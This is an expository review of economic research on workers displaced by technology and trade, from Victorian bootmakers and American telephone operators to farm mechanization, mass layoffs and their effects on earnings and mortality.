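About 220,000 people in England made boots in 1851, roughly one worker in thirty. They did most of the work by hand until the late 1850s, when manufacturers adapted the sewing machine to heavy leather. According to a report in the newsletter Platypus Economics on a talk by the economic historian Hillary Vipond, workers using the new methods could produce more than four times as much as before. In at least one district, thousands of workers went on strike for more than a year to stop the change. But boots became cheaper, and people bought more of them.

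The doctoral thesis *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (Vipond, 2024) uses machine learning to sort the job descriptions in about 180 million census records from 1851 to 1911, separating craft bootmakers from factory workers in the same industry. Vipond found that 152,000 craft jobs disappeared and 144,000 new jobs appeared in the industry, so bootmaking employment barely changed. Because England's population roughly doubled over the period, bootmaking became a much smaller part of the economy. Craft jobs declined in every county, but nearly half of the new jobs were in Northamptonshire and Leicestershire.

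Vipond linked individuals across censuses and found that existing bootmakers, particularly men, were rarely displaced. Instead, young men stopped entering the craft. Losing 152,000 of 220,000 jobs over 60 years is a decline of about 2 percent a year if the pace is steady. If men work for 40 to 50 years, 2 to 2.5 percent of them retire each year, so natural attrition could account for the whole decline.

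But the British census did not ask about pay, so it can't show whether workers who kept their trade also kept their income. A linked census of handloom weavers in the 1820s would have shown most of them still weaving, but not that their earnings had fallen to a fraction of what they once were. Vipond's finding is also less certain for women, who are the hardest to link across censuses. This matters because many of them stitched the uppers, the first job the machines took over.

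### American telephone operators

In 1920 about 4 percent of young, white, American-born working women were telephone operators. They connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Former operators remembered it as a good job that paid better than factory work, though it was exhausting. As many as 40 percent of operators left each year, so almost 14 percent of white women born in the United States around 1900 held the job at some point. AT&T did not hire Black operators until after 1940.

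Feigenbaum and Gross found that the company took decades to automate its network because operators' work was tied to nearly every other part of the business. In a smaller city, engineers spent two or three years preparing, then disconnected the old switchboards in a few minutes. After that, customers dialed their own local calls. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, kept its operators until 1939.

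Feigenbaum and Gross used AT&T records and more than 26,000 newspaper pages to date these switches. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent. This eliminated nearly 2 percent of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women there. The few operators who remained to handle long-distance calls and emergencies were usually older and more experienced.

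For later cohorts of young women, the share working as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, while the share with any job rose by 0.03 points. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change in the share with any job is roughly −0.8 to +0.9 points, which does not quite rule out that no other jobs replaced the lost ones. This is unlikely, however, because other occupations grew. Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 points, but the share in typing and secretarial work rose by 0.5 points and the share in restaurants by 0.8.

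Secretaries earned about as much as operators, while restaurant workers earned less. Women in their early twenties were more likely to benefit from the new office jobs, and teenagers mostly went into restaurants. Many of the extra secretaries worked in local industries that had never employed one. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that some doctors and lawyers had wanted stenographers all along but could not compete with the telephone company for staff. They found no clear fall in young women's wages, though they could not rule out a change of up to 10 percent in either direction. In the cities where the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment fell after the switch.

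Feigenbaum and Gross compared each woman who was already an operator with working women of similar age and background from the same neighborhood, then checked whether the gap between them differed between cities that had switched and cities that had not. The table shows the effect of a switch on operators at the next census.

| Outcome at the next census | Aged 16–20 at first | Aged 21–25 | Aged 26 and over |
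|---|---|---|---|
| Still a telephone company operator | −5 points | −7 points | −14 points |
| Working at all | −4 points | −3 points | −7 points |
| Typical pay in her occupation, if working | −6% | −6% | −4% |
| In a lower-paying occupation, if working | +7 points | +13 points | +9 points |

The employment estimates for the two younger groups are imprecise, but the loss for women over 25 is clear. These averages include many women who would have left anyway to marry or take another job. The switch cut the number of women who stayed on as operators by about a third. Older operators also became more likely to move away.

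The pay figures are typical 1940 earnings for women in each occupation, not the operators' own wages. A smaller, more direct survey by the US Women's Bureau found that, of 78 operators who lost their jobs in two cities, 18 were back with the telephone company a year later and 33 had found work elsewhere. Many had been unemployed in between and were earning less than before.

### Whether entrants adapt and incumbents lose

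Only the telephone study closely follows both entrants and incumbents, and it shows entrants adapting while incumbents lose. The other trades fit this pattern less well. Among bootmakers, the incumbents mostly kept their craft and the entrants had to look for other work. Vipond's results do not show whether those young men ended up better or worse off than their fathers.

The decline of hand spinning hurt even women who had never spun for a living. A woman who was 20 in 1834 had grown up after machines took over cotton spinning and much other spinning, yet she could still live in a parish with no winter work. Newcomers to handloom weaving also did badly, and their crowding into the trade lowered pay for everyone in it.

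The number of other jobs available probably explains much of the difference. Telephone companies cut about 2 percent of young women's jobs in growing cities where offices and restaurants were hiring. Spinning had employed 8 percent of the whole population, often in villages with little other work for women. But the trades also disappeared at different speeds and in different periods, and they employed different kinds of workers, so four cases are too few to separate these causes.

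In most of this research, "adapt" means only that a person had an occupation on census day. The US census first recorded wages in 1940, and a woman who spent three years out of work between censuses would look the same in the data as one who had never lost a job. Modern payroll records track each worker's pay from year to year, so researchers can measure those losses directly.

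## Natural experiments in farm mechanization and migration

In the middle decades of the 20th century, millions of people left southern farms while tractors and then cotton-picking machines took over the work. Sharecroppers worked a landlord's plot for a share of the crop, and the landlord supplied the housing, tools and mules. Unlike a displaced telephone operator, who could look for another job in the same city, a sharecropper who lost his place on a Mississippi plantation usually lost his house as well, and the nearest job outside farming might be hundreds of miles away.

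Like historians of English enclosure, historians of the South disagree about whether mechanization pushed people out or came after they left. Economists have studied this question using natural experiments, events that affected some places or people but not similar ones, for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

### Tractors, acreage payments and the cotton picker

Tractors were on sale long before most southern planters bought them. Hornbeck and Naidu (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, cite a 1933 estimate that replacing mules with tractors cut labor needs by about 30 percent. But tractors helped only with planting and tending cotton, and workers still had to pick it by hand. Suppose a plantation needs 30 workers in spring and 60 in the fall. Tractors free 9 workers in spring, but the planter still needs all 60 for the harvest. Many planters therefore kept families on the land under annual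 contracts, and because those families were also available in spring, a tractor saved the planters little.

Under the Agricultural Adjustment Act (AAA) of 1933, the federal government paid cotton growers to leave part of their land unplanted, which would shrink the crop and raise its price. Landlords were supposed to keep their tenants and share the payments with them. But a landlord with less cotton needed fewer families, and one who used hired hands could keep the whole payment. Whatley (1983) argues in *Labor for the Picking* that the program made land more valuable without securing tenants a share of the gain. It also made harvest labor easier to find, because displaced tenants and other unemployed people would pick cotton for wages. Landlords began replacing tenants and mules with wage workers and tractors in the 1930s, although informed observers in the 1920s had expected them to wait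 for a mechanical picker.

Historians had long blamed the AAA for the decline of sharecropping, but with little statistical evidence. Depew, Fishback and Rhode (2013), in *New Deal or No Deal in the Cotton South*, tested this and found that the program played a significant role in displacing Black and white sharecroppers. It also displaced Black managing tenants, who ran their plots more independently than sharecroppers did. Landlords who displaced these workers were violating their AAA contracts.

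The mechanical picker then removed the main reason for keeping a large workforce. The journalist Nicholas Lemann describes a 1944 demonstration near Clarksdale, Mississippi, where each machine picked about 1,000 pounds of cotton an hour, compared with about 20 for a good field hand. The machines spread through the region in the 1950s and 1960s. Some economists have concluded that the machines drove workers off the land, while others think planters bought them because workers were already leaving for better-paid jobs.

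### The Mississippi flood of 1927

In 1927 the Mississippi broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. Hornbeck and Naidu used the disaster to test whether a loss of labor could lead farms to mechanize.

The Red Cross set up refugee camps, which local planters effectively controlled. The camps housed 45 percent of the Black residents of the flooded areas in Mississippi, Louisiana and Arkansas. Guards forced Black men to work on the levees and beat people who tried to leave. Planters had long offered their workers some protection from white violence, and the camps destroyed much of the trust on which this arrangement depended. Many families, already away from home, kept going to Chicago and other northern cities.

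Hornbeck and Naidu compared 163 cotton-growing counties in four states from 1900 to 1970, according to how much of each county had flooded. In flooded counties, the Black share of the population fell by 14 percent between 1920 and 1930, relative to similar counties in the same state that stayed dry, and it did not recover. Hornbeck and Naidu also linked individuals between the 1920 and 1930 censuses and found that Black residents of flooded counties were 13.9 percentage points more likely to leave their county, while white residents were not significantly more likely to leave.

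The increase in machinery came later. Relative to dry counties, the value of farm equipment in flooded counties had only returned to its earlier level by 1930, but by 1940 it was well above that level. Flooded counties had about 0.04 more tractors per farm than dry ones in 1940, 0.17 more in 1954 and 0.62 more in 1970.

The gap between flooded and dry counties kept widening. If planters had simply replaced ruined equipment with newer models, the gap should have opened quickly and then closed as dry counties replaced their own old equipment. Planters also restocked their mules first. Hornbeck and Naidu checked whether land near a big river might have been due to mechanize anyway, and found little of the same change in counties near other major southern rivers, which had no such flood. Allowing for New Deal spending did not alter the results.

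This is good evidence that departures led to mechanization in the Mississippi valley, but it does not rule out that machines also displaced workers. The largest fall in the region's Black population came after 1940, when planters were also buying mechanical pickers, and by then flooded and dry counties could have differed in many ways besides the flood. Some observers at the time described a cycle in which a shortage of workers encouraged planters to buy machines, which then displaced more workers.

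Planters seem to have preferred cheap labor to the machines they adopted. They had pressed the Red Cross to send workers back to the plantations, and land values did not jump after the flood, as they might have if buyers had expected mechanized farms to be more profitable.

### The end of the Bracero program

Starting in 1942, the Bracero program brought Mexican men to the United States for seasonal farm work. At its height it supplied nearly half a million workers a year. The Kennedy administration argued that the Mexican workers held down American farmworkers' pay, and in 1962 it raised the wage that farmers had to offer the Mexican workers. The program ended on the last day of 1964.

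In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017) collected records from government archives to test whether excluding braceros, who were Mexican seasonal farm workers, benefited American workers. They measured each state's exposure as the Mexican share of its seasonal farm labor in 1955, then used difference-in-differences to compare more and less exposed states. Because the government excluded braceros as a group, the results do not depend on which workers chose to leave.

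The researchers first calculated what should have happened if farmers had not changed their methods:

percentage rise in farm wages ≈ 0.4 × braceros' percentage share of the workforce

In a state where braceros made up 30 percent of the workforce, wages should have risen by about 12 percent. If farmers could add equipment but not switch to a different kind of technology or crop, the multiplier falls to 0.1 and the predicted rise to 3 percent. The data ruled out both predictions. NBER's *The Effects of Excluding Low-Skill Foreign Workers* (2017) reports raw increases in real farm wages between 1964 and 1969 of about 14 percent in states that had used braceros and about 21 percent in states that had not. Farmers in the states that had used braceros also did not hire more Americans than before.

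A machine that roughly doubled each worker's tomato harvest had been available since the late 1950s, but few California growers used it until the braceros had gone. They then adopted it rapidly. Growers in Ohio, which their departure did not affect, made no such switch.

A simple example shows why wages might not move. Suppose a district has 100 tomato fields, each needing ten workers to harvest by hand or five with a machine. With 800 workers, growers can harvest 60 fields by hand and 40 by machine. If 240 workers leave, the remaining 560 can still harvest every field, 12 by hand and 88 by machine. Each method still takes the same number of workers per field, so an extra worker is worth no more to a grower than before.

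Where no good machine existed, as with asparagus and strawberries, farmers mostly grew less. Clemens and colleagues found large and lasting falls in output for five of the six major crops in this group. Undocumented workers could have replaced the braceros without appearing in the main figures, but border arrests rose little in the following years, and a broader count of farmworkers gave similar results. The study covers the American labor market, so it cannot show what happened to the Mexican workers who lost their seasonal income.

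The shortage also encouraged inventors. In *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, San (2021) counted 2,563 harvesting and mowing patents that mentioned one of 16 crops. After 1964, patents rose sharply for crops that had relied heavily on foreign workers compared with crops that had not, and the difference lasted more than 15 years. Even so, farm values fell in the more exposed counties. As in the flooded counties, owners adapted to losing cheap labor but would have been better off keeping it.

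San suggests that the same process could limit automation by AI. If displaced workers push wages down, employers have less reason to replace the next group. This effect would be weak if the machines got cheaper faster than wages fell.

### What the Great Migration did for those who moved

Displaced sharecroppers joined the Great Migration, in which millions of Black Americans left the South for cities in the North and West between about 1910 and 1970. Many left because of low pay, segregation and racial violence rather than mechanization. Their later lives therefore show how moving affected people from a poor farming region, not the effect of displacement alone.

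Black, Sanders and colleagues (2011), in *The Impact of the Great Migration on Mortality of African Americans*, studied Black people born in five Deep South states between 1916 and 1932. By 1970, 49 percent of those born in Mississippi and 32 percent of those born in Louisiana lived outside the former Confederate states. Men who had moved out of the South had incomes 65 to 79 percent higher than men who had stayed.

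Moving did not cause all of that difference. Migrants had about two more years of schooling, and they may also have been healthier or more ambitious. Adjusting for schooling narrowed the income gap only moderately, but researchers cannot adjust for ambition in the same way. Northern housing also cost more, which offset some of the wage gain. The sociologists Suzanne Eichenlaub, Stewart Tolnay and Trent Alexander argued in 2010 that many migrants did little better than similar people who had stayed.

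Black and colleagues linked Medicare and Social Security records to find people's birthplaces and dates of death. Surprisingly, among those who reached 65, migrants and stayers were about equally likely to survive to 70. If the migrants started out healthier, something in the North may have harmed them, because they should otherwise have lived longer.

To measure the harm, the researchers used birth near a railroad as an instrumental variable. People born in a town within about three miles of one were about 6 percentage points more likely to move north, because the journey was easier. For people whose decision to move depended on being born near a railroad, moving lowered the chance of surviving from age 65 to 70 by about 4 percentage points, and from 65 to 75 by about 9.

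The team published a revised version in 2015. The University of Chicago's *African Americans who fled South during Great Migration led shorter lives* summarizes its results:

| Chance of living from 65 to 70 | Stayed in the South | Moved |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 82.5% | 75% |
| Women | 90% | 85% |

On average, migrants died 1.5 years earlier than they would have in the South. They had much higher death rates from cirrhosis and lung disease, which suggests that drinking and smoking contributed. Black also points to factory pollution, crowding and the stress of housing discrimination.

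The estimate assumes that railroads affected survival only through migration. In the 2011 version, a 6-point difference in migration and a 4-point effect on survival to 70 imply that people born near a railroad were about a quarter of a percentage point less likely to reach that age. If growing up in a railroad town reduced survival by even that much on its own, it would account for the whole result. Leaving out the larger southern cities barely changed the estimates, so city childhoods probably don't explain them, but small railroad towns may still have differed from the countryside. The main records also miss most people who died before 65. In separate figures for 1980, migrants in their late forties to mid-sixties had death rates no higher than those of stayers.

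The migrants' children and grandchildren gained less from the North than earlier arrivals' families had. In *Can You Move to Opportunity?*, Derenoncourt (2022) studied upward mobility, meaning how far children from poorer families move up the income distribution. She found that the growth of northern cities' Black populations between 1940 and 1970 reduced how much Black families gained from raising children there. That growth accounts for 27 percent of the North's present gap in upward mobility between Black and white children.

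Migrants may have chosen cities whose prospects were already changing, so Derenoncourt predicted each city's inflow from earlier migration patterns. If people from one Mississippi county had gone to Detroit before 1940, later hardship in that county would tend to send more people to Detroit, regardless of conditions in Detroit itself. This method could still mislead if cities with established migrant communities were also more likely to lose their factories for other reasons.

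Derenoncourt concluded that the cities had changed, after also considering whether the later migrants' families had poorer prospects. She points to continuing segregation and to rising crime and policing as plausible reasons. Her finding that the North's advantage shrank does not show that these children would have done better in the South. In the Stone Centre's *Can you move to opportunity?*, she argues that governments should also support the communities where people already live, instead of relying on them to move.

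### Norwegian milkmaids

In Norway, young women usually milked cows by hand until farms began widely adopting milking machines after the Second World War. Ager, Goñi and Salvanes (2023), in *Gender-Biased Technological Change*, combined farm censuses with a national population register to follow these women. In areas with many dairy farms, the machines pushed young women out of farming, and the women moved to cities, where they got more education and better-paid work.

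Comparing the women who left with those who stayed would have raised the same problem as in the American South, since the most capable might have left first. The researchers could avoid this by comparing areas with more and less dairy farming, and women with men. According to the American Economic Association, women eventually gained about 5 percentile ranks in the income distribution relative to men. Part of this change could have come from men doing worse, for example by staying on small farms, but the women's degrees and new jobs suggest that much of it came from women doing better.

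Youth probably helped the milkmaids, who had decades to use a new qualification. But it cannot explain why they did better than the southern migrants, most of whom also moved as young adults, between about 18 and 37. Both groups moved away, while few American factory workers did so after more recent closures.

Schooling is a more likely reason. Most Black migrants had finished school in the segregated South before they left, while many Norwegian women continued their education in the cities. A degree could then lead to skilled work in Norway's growing service and public sectors. Northern employers in the United States also needed workers, so migrants could earn more there. But much of the demand was for factory labor, and many of those factories later closed.

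Black migrants also faced discrimination that limited where they could live and which jobs they could get. Norwegian women faced barriers because of their sex, but they did not have to live in segregated neighborhoods. This could help explain why higher pay in the American North did not bring better health or lasting gains for the next generation.

The contrast is weaker than it appears because the researchers measured different outcomes. The Norwegian results cover education and income, and southern migrants also had higher incomes. A study of Norwegian women's life expectancy might find harms that their earnings do not show. Two countries are also too few to separate the effects of schooling, urban jobs and discrimination.

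Ager draws a lesson for AI in a University of Mannheim (2024) press release, urging governments and employers to help workers learn new skills in good time. The milkmaids' experience supports this advice for young people who can move to places with jobs, but it is much weaker evidence that retraining would work for a 50-year-old with a mortgage and a family to support.

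## Payroll and death records of workers who lost their jobs

The Norwegian milkmaids left farming when they were young, but the main American payroll studies follow people who lost their jobs after years with one employer, many of them in their 30s or 40s. State governments collect quarterly pay records to run unemployment insurance, and the Social Security Administration keeps yearly pay records and a file of deaths. Economists can use these records to follow a person's pay for decades and to study whether losing a job shortens people's lives.

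### The mass-layoff design

Pay records show when a worker left a firm but not why. Some people leave for a better job, and employers dismiss others for poor work. Economists therefore look at firms that quickly shed much of their staff, because a firm that cuts a third of its jobs is probably reacting to its own troubles rather than any one employee's performance.

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, developed a method that many later studies copied. They took a 5 percent sample of Pennsylvania's workers and kept those who had worked for the same firm since at least 1974. Workers counted as displaced if they left between 1980 and 1986 and their firm's workforce in the following year was more than 30 percent below its late-1970s peak. They then used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in these workers' pay with the change for similar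 workers who kept their jobs through 1986.

Six years after losing their jobs, workers earned about $1,500 a quarter less than they could have expected had they kept them. The loss was 25 percent of their old pay, and their earnings showed little sign of recovery after the third year.

Their pay had started to fall about three years before they left, partly because struggling firms used temporary layoffs first. By the final quarter, it was $1,000 below the expected level. A study with only one year of earlier pay records would have missed this decline and estimated the loss at little more than half its true size.

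Even in a mass layoff, firms choose whom to lay off. If they pick workers whose pay was already growing slowly, the estimated loss will include a pay gap that would have opened without the layoff. But when Jacobson and colleagues allowed each worker's pay to have its own trend, the estimated loss got larger. Another check compares everyone at shrinking firms, including those who stayed, with everyone at stable firms, so that the choice of whom to lay off doesn't affect the comparison. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, report that this gives very similar results.

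The choice of comparison group matters more. Most studies exclude from it people who quit or who lost jobs in smaller cuts. Adding them lowers the estimated loss by about a quarter, since some of them lost pay too.

### Booms, recessions and the lifetime cost

Davis and von Wachter used national Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. Their main results cover men aged 50 or under who had spent at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees. Men who lost their jobs in an expansion fell behind by 25 percent of their old pay in the first year, and were still about 10 percent behind 10 to 20 years later. For men who lost their jobs in a recession, the shortfall was 39 percent in the first year and 15 to 20 percent in the long run.

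To turn these yearly losses into a single sum, economists calculate a present value. They count later losses for less, because a dollar received today could earn interest in the meantime. With a 5 percent interest rate and a 20-year horizon, the formula is:

present value = sum over years *s* = 1 to 20 of (loss in year *s*) ÷ 1.05^(*s* − 1)

Take a man who earned $40,000 a year and whose losses roughly follow the pattern for an expansion:

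| Years after job loss | Yearly loss | Simple total | Present value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 (25%) | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 2–10 | $6,000 (15%) | $54,000 | $42,647 |
| 11–20 | $4,000 (10%) | $40,000 | $19,910 |
| All 20 years | | $104,000 | $72,557 |

After discounting, he has lost 1.8 years of his old pay, close to the average of 1.7 years that Davis and von Wachter found for men. Without discounting, the loss would be 2.6 years, so the choice of interest rate matters a good deal. The calculation leaves out unemployment benefits, which usually replace a modest share of the lost pay.

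Workers lost much more pay when they were laid off during periods of high unemployment. Men lost an average of 1.4 years of their old pay if national unemployment was below 6 percent, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. Women lost 1.5 years on average and 3.3 in recessions. Men in their 20s who lost a job in a recession lost four years of their old pay, though that pay was low. Part of the gap may arise because different kinds of jobs disappear in a recession.

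Local conditions mattered in Pennsylvania too. Workers from the Pittsburgh region, where unemployment was very high, lost $700 a quarter more in the long run than those from around Philadelphia, even after Jacobson and his co-authors adjusted for industry. But they estimated that the average loss would have been only 30 percent smaller if the whole state's economy had been as healthy as Philadelphia's. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited*, Couch and Placzek (2010) found smaller losses in Connecticut, at more than 30 percent of earnings at first and up to 15 percent after six years. They attribute the difference to Pennsylvania's unusually high share of displaced workers who claimed unemployment benefits. In both states, losses were concentrated among those workers.

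### Why pay stays low

Jacobson and his co-authors left out anyone who went a whole calendar year without pay, so most of the 25 percent loss they measured in Pennsylvania came from people who had found work but earned less, not from long unemployment. These workers' quarterly pay could have fallen because of shorter hours or a lower wage.

*Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2020) separates the effect of fewer hours from that of lower hourly wages, using records from Washington state, where employers report hours as well as pay. It follows workers who lost jobs in the Great Recession, which began at the end of 2007. Their hourly wages fell when they changed jobs, then rose slowly, and this explained most of their long-term loss of earnings.

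Lost employer premiums accounted for only 17 percent of displaced workers' losses in Washington. An employer premium is the extra that some firms pay compared with what others pay similar people. If a mill pays $30 an hour for work that earns $25 elsewhere, a worker who leaves it would lose the extra $5. Economists had suspected that displaced workers lose these premiums, but 70 percent of those in Washington moved to firms whose premiums were as high or higher, and their wages still fell substantially.

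Lachowska and colleagues attribute more than half of the wage loss to the match between a worker and a particular employer. For example, a mechanic who has spent 15 years with one plant's aging machines is worth more there than at another plant that pays just as well. Researchers infer the value of a match from pay that neither the worker's usual wage nor the employer's premium explains, so it may also include other things, such as rewards for seniority.

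Some skills transfer within an industry or sector. In Pennsylvania, displaced factory workers who found another factory job earned 18 to 20 percent less than expected six years later, compared with 38 percent less for those who left manufacturing. This gap may overstate how much changing sectors reduces earnings, since the workers who left could have been those other factories did not want.

Skills can also lose their value because the work changes. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, used the skills listed in nearly all online job advertisements to measure how much technology had changed each occupation. They estimate that technological change accounts for 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss. For example, a bookkeeper who loses her job might find that every new opening requires software she has never used, and take a lower-paid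 job as a clerk, where her old skills still count. The results come mainly from workers like her, who leave the occupations that technology has changed most.

That 45 percent is not the share of layoffs that technology caused. The bookkeeper's firm may have closed because it lost a big customer, and technology then made it harder for her to find similar work. It also can't be added to the Washington percentages, because a worker with outdated skills may appear in the Washington data as someone who lost a good match.

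### Workers at firms that automated

*What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2023) provides a more direct test, using Dutch records of what firms spent on automation. Firms tend to spend little on automation for years and then undertake a large project, so the researchers could compare workers before and after such a project with similar workers at firms that automated later.

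Automation made existing employees more likely to leave their firms. Over five years, existing employees lost earnings totaling 9 percent of one year's pay on average, mostly because they worked fewer days. Losses were larger for older workers, workers with a mid-level education and workers at smaller firms. Investment in computers did not cause such losses. An earlier version of the study, *Automatic Reaction*, found little change in wage rates and reported that benefits replaced only part of the lost income.

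The Dutch figure of 9 percent of a year's pay is an average over everyone who worked at the firm, including those who stayed and lost nothing. If one worker in ten bore the whole loss, that worker would have lost 90 percent of a year's pay, compared with the 85 percent that the displaced man in the worked example lost over his first five years, before discounting. The study still gives reason to think automation did less damage overall than mass layoffs. Automation was more gradual and displaced far fewer people.

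### Deaths after job loss

Sick people are more likely to lose their jobs, so a higher death rate among people who have been out of work is weak evidence that job loss shortens lives. Public Health Watch's *A weekly roundup of public health news* describes an American study from April 2026 in which people with one layoff had a 23 percent higher risk of dying before 65, but poor health could have contributed to both the layoffs and the deaths. Mass layoffs give better evidence, because one worker's poor health does not cause a firm to lose a third of its staff.

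*Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) matched the Pennsylvania pay records to deaths anywhere in the United States up to 2006. It studied men who had worked for the same main employer from 1974 to 1979. In the year after job loss, displaced men died at a rate 50 to 100 percent higher than expected. If 4 in every 1,000 men of a given age would normally die in a year, 6 to 8 in every 1,000 displaced men would die.

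The increase in the men's death rate shrank quickly, but 20 years after they lost their jobs it was still 10 to 15 percent. If that increase lasted for the rest of their lives, men who lost their jobs at 40 would die 1.0 to 1.5 years earlier on average. The death rate rose little for men who lost their jobs close to retirement.

To check whether firms had laid off their least healthy men, Sullivan and von Wachter also compared everyone at shrinking firms with everyone at stable ones, and found similar results. There is more doubt about how far the results apply elsewhere, because Pennsylvania's recession in the early 1980s was exceptionally severe. Davis and von Wachter treat these deaths as a very bad case.

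Lower pay could explain much of the long-term rise in death rates. Displacement cut the men's average long-run earnings by 15 to 20 percent. Sullivan and von Wachter estimate, from how death rates varied with pay in the same data, that a drop of that size would account for 50 to 75 percent of the extra deaths, and more erratic earnings for another 20 to 25 percent. These estimates rest on correlations, and the records did not show who had lost health insurance.

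Scandinavian registers help separate the effects of losing a job from those of losing health insurance, because public health care there covers people with and without jobs. In Sweden, researchers studied everyone who lost a job when a workplace closed in 1987 or 1988. Men's death rate was 44 percent higher over the next four years but not after that, and women's overall death rate did not rise. Suicides and alcohol-related deaths roughly doubled among men and women in the short run. *Job loss is bad for your health* (Eliason and Storrie, 2009) followed hospital stays after the same closures for 12 years. Men and women had more stays for alcohol-related illness, and men also had more for traffic accidents and self-harm, but stays for heart attacks and strokes did not increase.

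The Danish results look more like Pennsylvania's. *Effect of job loss due to plant closure on mortality and hospitalization* (Browning and Heinesen, 2012) used records for the whole population from 1980 to 2006 to study men with steady work histories whose workplaces closed. Deaths rose, including from suicide and circulatory disease. According to *Mortality, morbidity and occupational decline*, the increase was almost 80 percent in the year of job loss and 34 percent in the year after, and some of it remained 20 years later.

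Studies from both countries find an early rise in men's deaths, but they differ on heart disease and the long run. One possible reason is that Sweden had a deep slump in the early 1990s, when many people in the Swedish comparison group probably lost their jobs too, which would hide any lasting difference. The Danish findings also changed over time. In *Job displacement and stress-related health outcomes*, Browning, Dano and Heinesen (2006) found no effect on hospital stays for stress-related disease and thought their data large enough to detect even a small one. The later Danish study covered more people and is the better guide, but the reversal is a reason not to rely on any single register study.

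Job loss also appears to raise men's risk of death in other countries. Amorim, Britto and colleagues (2024), in *Job Loss, Unemployment Insurance, and Health*, found that mass layoffs in Brazil raised men's risk of death by 23 percent and did not affect women's. *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality* (2015) reports that sudden firm closures in the Netherlands led to 6 extra deaths per 1,000 older men within five years. That conflicts with the small effect found among Pennsylvania workers near retirement.

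A man's job loss may also raise his wife's risk of death. *In Sickness and in Health*, a study of Finnish records by Gathmann, Huttunen and colleagues, found 1,100 extra deaths for every 100,000 men who lost their jobs, about 660 among the men and 440 among their spouses. A woman's job loss had no comparable effect on the couple.

### Why losses differ across Europe

Separate national studies are hard to compare because researchers define displacement differently. Earlier studies had found small earnings losses in Austria and more persistent ones in Sweden. *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues, 2023) used the same research design for seven countries and reversed that ranking. Losses were smallest in Sweden and Denmark, larger in Austria and France, and three times the Nordic level in Italy, Spain and Portugal.

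The main difference between north and south was that displaced workers in southern Europe were less likely to find another job. Unlike in Washington state, lost employer premiums explained a substantial part of the fall in wages in all seven countries, so they cannot account for most of the gap between north and south.

The Finnish research institute VATT's release *Active labour market policies reduce earnings declines following job loss* links the smaller earnings losses in Nordic countries to programs that help unemployed people train and search for work. The link is plausible, since Denmark and Sweden spend heavily on such programs. But employers there have also usually hired more than employers in Spain or Italy, and seven countries are too few to separate the two explanations.

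Comparing different years within one country can help show the effect of labor demand, because a country's institutions change much less than its demand for labor. In the United States, displaced workers' losses were twice as large when unemployment was high as when it was low. Spanish unemployment has at times been more than twice the highest American rate in Davis and von Wachter's data, so weak demand might produce even a threefold gap in losses.

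*Reconsidering the Cost of Job Loss* (Cederlöf, 2025) uses a rule under which Swedish firms lay off their most recent hires first. It compares workers who just lost their jobs under this rule with those who just kept them. Workers who lost jobs in small layoffs recovered fully, while those in mass layoffs had permanent losses. Both groups had access to the same government programs, which evidently did not prevent lasting harm when many people lost their jobs together. The programs may still have reduced the harm, and trials of training and job-search help are a better way to measure by how much.

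### People the design leaves out

Cederlöf's result also means that mass-layoff studies overstate the cost of an ordinary job loss. These studies also cover a limited group. Only about a third of male workers aged 50 or under in the industries Davis and von Wachter studied met their requirements for tenure and firm size. Self-employed people and most recent hires do not appear.

Mass-layoff studies also leave out young people who would once have been hired, because they have no earlier job in the records from which to measure a loss. Suppose a mill with 1,000 workers stops recruiting and loses 3 percent of its staff to retirement each year. After 20 years it has about 540 workers, but by the mass-layoff definition it has displaced no one. England's bootmaking craft shrank mostly in this way.

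Some workers who keep their jobs also lose income. When Jacobson and colleagues compared displaced workers with coworkers who had stayed at the same firm, the estimated loss fell by about 20 percent, because the coworkers' pay had fallen behind too. A shop assistant near a closed mill may also keep her job but work fewer hours. If she is in the comparison group, her lower pay makes the estimate of the millworkers' losses too low.

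## Comparisons of regions that lost industry: jobs, migration and recovery

Comparisons of whole regions cover people payroll studies miss, such as those entering the workforce and workers in nearby shops. They also show whether new jobs arrive and whether people move away.

The most detailed comparisons concern the China shock. Until 2007, American commuting zones that made the same goods as China lost factory jobs, and other local employers did not hire enough people to make up for those losses. In a review of the evidence, Autor and colleagues list similar regional losses in Britain, France, Italy, Spain and Norway. Losses were smaller in Germany and Switzerland, which were selling more to China, and some Japanese regions gained jobs because their factories used imported Chinese parts.

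### How exposed places regained jobs

To find out what happened after 2007, Autor and colleagues linked employers' pay records to census and tax data for 43 states. The data run from 2000, the year before China joined the World Trade Organization, to 2019. With them, they could count the jobs in each commuting zone and follow the people who had held those jobs.

The table compares a highly exposed zone, meaning one standard deviation above the average, with an average zone. The first three rows give the change in jobs since 2000 as a percentage of the zone's working-age population in that year.

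| Gap between a highly exposed zone and an average one | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Factory jobs | −0.8 points | −1.4 points |
| Other jobs | +0.5 points | +3.5 points |
| All jobs | −0.3 points | +2.1 points |
| Share of working-age adults with a job | −1.4 points | −1.0 point |

The factory jobs never came back, and by 2019 the gap equaled about one factory job in seven. But after 2010, other employers in the exposed zones hired rapidly. Health care and education accounted for more than half of the gains, followed by shops and then restaurants and hotels.

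The share of adults with a job still fell, because the population grew faster than the number of jobs. In 2000, about 75 of every 100 working-age adults in these records had a job. Adding two jobs and five adults to that group would lower the share to about 73 percent. The gap in employment rates was statistically significant in 2010. The estimated gap of one percentage point in 2019 was not, so employment rates in exposed zones may have recovered by then.

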